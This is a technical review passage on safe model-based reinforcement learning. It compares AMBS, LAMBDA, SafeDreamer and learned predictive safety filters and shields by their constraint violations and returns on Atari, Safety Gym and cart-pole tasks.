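Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, with 10 million environment interactions per agent. Unsafe events included being hit, crashing a car and letting a weapon overheat. They compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3, DreamerV3 with a Lagrange penalty, and two model-free agents without safety measures, Rainbow and IQN. The table shows violations during training, and its model-free column gives the lower of the Rainbow and IQN counts.

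| Game | DreamerV3 | With Lagrange penalty | With AMBS | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 24,019 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 188,363 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 108,000 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 284,909 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 53,516 |

Compared with plain DreamerV3, AMBS reduced violations by 97% on KungFuMaster but by only 21% on Enduro, a racing game. On Enduro, both model-free agents had fewer violations than AMBS, although neither was trained to avoid them. Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation but suspect that DreamerV3 is less suited to the game.

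AMBS also matched or beat the best scores of the other DreamerV3 agents. On Seaquest, its best episode scored 145,550 points, compared with 4,860 for plain DreamerV3. Avoiding hits probably helps an agent to score in these games, so they provide little evidence about tasks in which safety conflicts with reward. Each method also had only one run, and the best episode of a single run is a noisy measure. In the earlier experiment with DreamerV2, the filter reduced violations on Seaquest by 69%, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040.

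On three of the five games, AMBS had more violations than the permitted risk allows. A 10% chance of a violation in every 30 steps works out to about one violation per 300 steps, or 33,000 in 10 million. Some violations may last several steps and be counted more than once, but errors in the model, the critics or the backup policy probably also contributed. All of these start untrained, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees early in training.

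### When the policy keeps fighting the filter

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' navigation benchmark, the safe route to a goal is often longer than the dangerous one. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the original AMBS gave very uneven returns there. They attribute this to a cycle in which the task policy tries to go straight through a hazard, the backup policy brakes, and the task policy heads for the hazard again. Because the task policy is trained on reward alone, it has no incentive to go around the hazard.

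They therefore added a penalty critic, which lets the task policy take future cost into account. The table compares this version against DreamerV3 with a Lagrange penalty.

| Task | Environment interactions | Return, AMBS / Lagrange | Violations, AMBS / Lagrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 17.3 / 19.2 | 9,354 / 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 10.6 / 15.8 | 29,720 / 52,157 |
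| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 8.9 / 11.2 | 11,423 / 28,639 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 million | 16.6 / 19.7 | 19,039 / 46,153 |

The filter cut violations by roughly half or more, but on PointGoal2, which has more hazards, it also lowered the return by a third. Both agents learn in a world model, so the comparison shows the effect of the filter and its penalty critic, not the benefit of having a model.

Judging by the shorter runs on the same task, about half of the violations in the 10-million-step runs probably happened in the first million steps, when the model and the critics are least reliable. In the long runs, the version with the simple penalty critic became less stable. Two versions with more elaborate penalties had higher returns, 19.5 and 18.7, and slightly fewer violations.

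### LAMBDA and the model-free learners

A world model can also be used to train a safe policy that runs without a filter. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) does this with LAMBDA, which maintains a probability distribution over world models. LAMBDA samples five models, simulates 15 steps in each, and uses critics to estimate the reward and cost beyond that. It takes the highest of the five estimates for both reward, which encourages exploration, and cost, which makes the agent cautious. A Lagrange penalty then keeps the estimated cost under the limit.

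LAMBDA trains heavily on steps imagined by its learned model, about 12 million for each real episode of 1,000 steps. On the point robot, a million real steps correspond to half an hour of driving, but the computation takes about 18 hours.

As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with three model-free constrained learners on six Safety Gym tasks, after 1 million environment interactions on three tasks and 2 million on the other three. The table gives reward and cost as multiples of those of a fully trained, unconstrained PPO agent. DoggoGoal1 uses a four-legged robot.

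| Method | Reward, all tasks | Reward without DoggoGoal1 | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.47 |
| CPO | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

LAMBDA was the only method whose final policy stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks. Its high average reward comes mostly from DoggoGoal1, where it scored 5.4 and every model-free method scored below zero. On the other five tasks, CPO earned more reward on average than LAMBDA but exceeded the cost limit every time.

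The world model did not reduce the cost per real step. LAMBDA's was 17% higher during training than TRPO-Lagrangian's and 14% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. But those two had hardly learned the tasks, and a robot that barely moves incurs little cost. On most tasks, the model-free learners needed many more interactions to reach LAMBDA's reward, and violations continue to accumulate during those interactions. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA incurred a total cost of about 34,000 in a million steps. As and colleagues describe meeting the cost limit during learning as an open problem and suggest giving the agent the cost function in advance.

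LAMBDA failed on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. The box hides the goal from the camera. LAMBDA solved the task when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent. The model-free learners had a simulated range sensor that objects do not block, so the comparison was unfair to LAMBDA on this task.

### SafeDreamer and the value of a critic

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) combined the newer DreamerV3 world model with cost critics in *SafeDreamer* and tested it on five image-based tasks from Safety Gymnasium. After 2 million training steps, one version earned about the same reward as LAMBDA at a 94.3% lower cost. That figure describes the trained policy, but Huang and colleagues report that their agents also behaved safely from early in training. On two tasks with numerical observations instead of images, model-free methods reduced their costs but struggled to earn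 reward, and SafeDreamer did better on both measures.

SafeDreamer has one version that trains a policy in imagination and two that plan at every step. The planners generate many action sequences in the world model and discard those whose predicted cost is too high. If too few remain, they look for the lowest cost and ignore reward. To avoid relying on the critic to decide which sequences to discard, they extrapolate the cost of the predicted steps to the whole episode. With a horizon of 15, for example, one unsafe step would count as about 67 in an episode of 1,000 steps. One planner also uses a cost critic to rank the sequences that pass, and it was more cautious than the other on a task with many obstacles.

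Two experiments support the use of critics. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the true simulator as its model but had no cost critic. The planner struggled to stay safe on a task with moving obstacles, and they attribute this to its limited horizon. As and colleagues replaced LAMBDA's policy and critics with a planner in the same world model, and performance became considerably worse.

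The quality of the learned model still matters. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended strongly on the size of the latent state and on training the model to reconstruct images. An obstacle that covers only a few pixels contributes little to the reconstruction error, so a model can omit it and still seem accurate.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies the same idea to recorded driving. It trains DreamerV3 on views from above, then trains a driving policy on futures the model predicts, along with safety estimates. Training the policy needs no new environment interaction, but the model still has to predict what happens after actions that the recorded drivers never took.

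### Images unlike the training data

A filter can learn a reachability value on latent states, much as it would on positions and speeds. It can then guard against failures that are easy to label in an image but hard to write as equations, such as a spilled drink.

A network assigns some latent state to every image, even one unlike its training images. If a robot's training images only show cups on level tables, its model may represent a cup on a slope as one on a level table and predict a safe future. A critic trained on the model's predictions will then score the state as safe.

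One remedy is to train several latent dynamics models and treat states where they strongly disagree as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe. The reachability value then also marks states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar ones, so the backup policy learns to turn back before it is too late. Held-out data can help set the threshold for disagreement. Like any ensemble, this method misses mistakes that all the models share. It also blocks the exploration the models would need to learn about unfamiliar states.

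LAMBDA takes the highest of five cost estimates, which is a milder form of the same caution. When As and colleagues averaged the sampled models' predictions instead, the agent's policies were less safe and earned less reward.

### Learning a planner's parameters

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* keeps the form of a predictive safety filter but learns its contents. In a conventional filter, an engineer calculates the inequalities on the plan from the equations of motion. The learned filter solves

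$$\min_y\ \tfrac{1}{2}y^\top P y + q^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Hy + W x + b \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is the current state and $y$ contains the planned actions. $P$ and $q$ express the distance from the proposed action. Reinforcement learning sets $H$, $W$ and $b$, which for a cart balancing a pole are only 270 numbers. The training reward penalises violations and unnecessary corrections over whole episodes, so the filter can learn to avoid dangers beyond an ordinary planner's horizon. It learns this from violations during training, as a critic does.

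The filter is fast because its solver runs for a fixed number of steps, typically ten. It needs 36 to 120 times fewer calculations per step than the conventional filter.

The simple structure also allows a proof of safety after training. A program searches for a safe state and a proposed action for which the filter's output leads out of the safe set. If it can prove that no such pair exists, the system stays safe indefinitely. But the proof requires known linear equations of motion, so only the training is model-free. The proof also assumes that the solver reaches the exact optimum, which ten steps don't guarantee.

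In simulation, the researchers added noise to a controller's commands and ran each filter for 100 episodes per setting. The table shows the share of cart-pole steps with a violation at two high noise levels. "Failed" means the solver found no valid plan.

| Filter | Balancing, noise 5 | Balancing, noise 8 | Tracking, noise 5 | Tracking, noise 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 85.3% | 23.3% | 97.3% |
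| Conventional predictive filter | 0% | failed | 68.1% | failed |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.4% | 9.6% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Learned predictive filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one tracking test, the conventional filter did worse than no filter. It used a linear approximation of the cart-pole, while the simulation used the full nonlinear equations, so part of the learned filter's advantage comes from the conventional filter's inaccurate model. On a system of four water tanks with linear equations, neither predictive filter had any violations, and the conventional one changed the noisy controller's commands much less than the learned one did. The paper doesn't report how many environment interactions the learned filter needed for training.

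### Adding learning to a filter that already works

Learning can make a reliable safety filter less restrictive. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) starts with a predictive filter that uses a model of how a wheeled robot moves. It replaces the filter's hard limits on the distance to obstacles with penalties, and a learned "supervisor" adjusts the weights of these penalties as the robot drives. This removes the hard guarantee, but conflicting limits no longer cause the solver to fail.

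In three simulated environments, the robot had almost no collisions in a million training steps, while some model-free methods had up to 200. A filter with fixed settings had none, but its agent reached the fewest goals in the two harder environments. Dawood and colleagues gave the supervisor no information about the goal. When they added that information and a reward for reaching goals, collisions increased because the supervisor had more to explore.

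*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) keeps the hard guarantee, assuming it is given a correct safety check and a fallback controller. It uses the agent's model only to choose among safe actions, so an error in the model can cause a detour but not a violation. If the policy would fail the check within the next $N$ steps, the shield copies the agent's action scores for nearby states. It then updates the copy with simulated steps, in which the safety check also replaces unsafe actions, and uses the updated scores to pick an action.

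Jin and colleagues tested this in grids of at most 49 squares that changed after training. When new obstacles blocked the learned route, an agent without a shield hit them, and one whose shield simply stopped it never reached the goal. With the predictive shield and $N = 1$, the agent got around the obstacles by a route that was on average 6% longer than the best one. In another grid, where a closed gate opened at the third step, waiting was the best choice, so the shield that simply stops the agent did slightly better than the predictive one. The method doesn't yet handle freely moving obstacles well, because a safe prediction has to include every square an obstacle could reach, which can be more than half the grid within a few steps.
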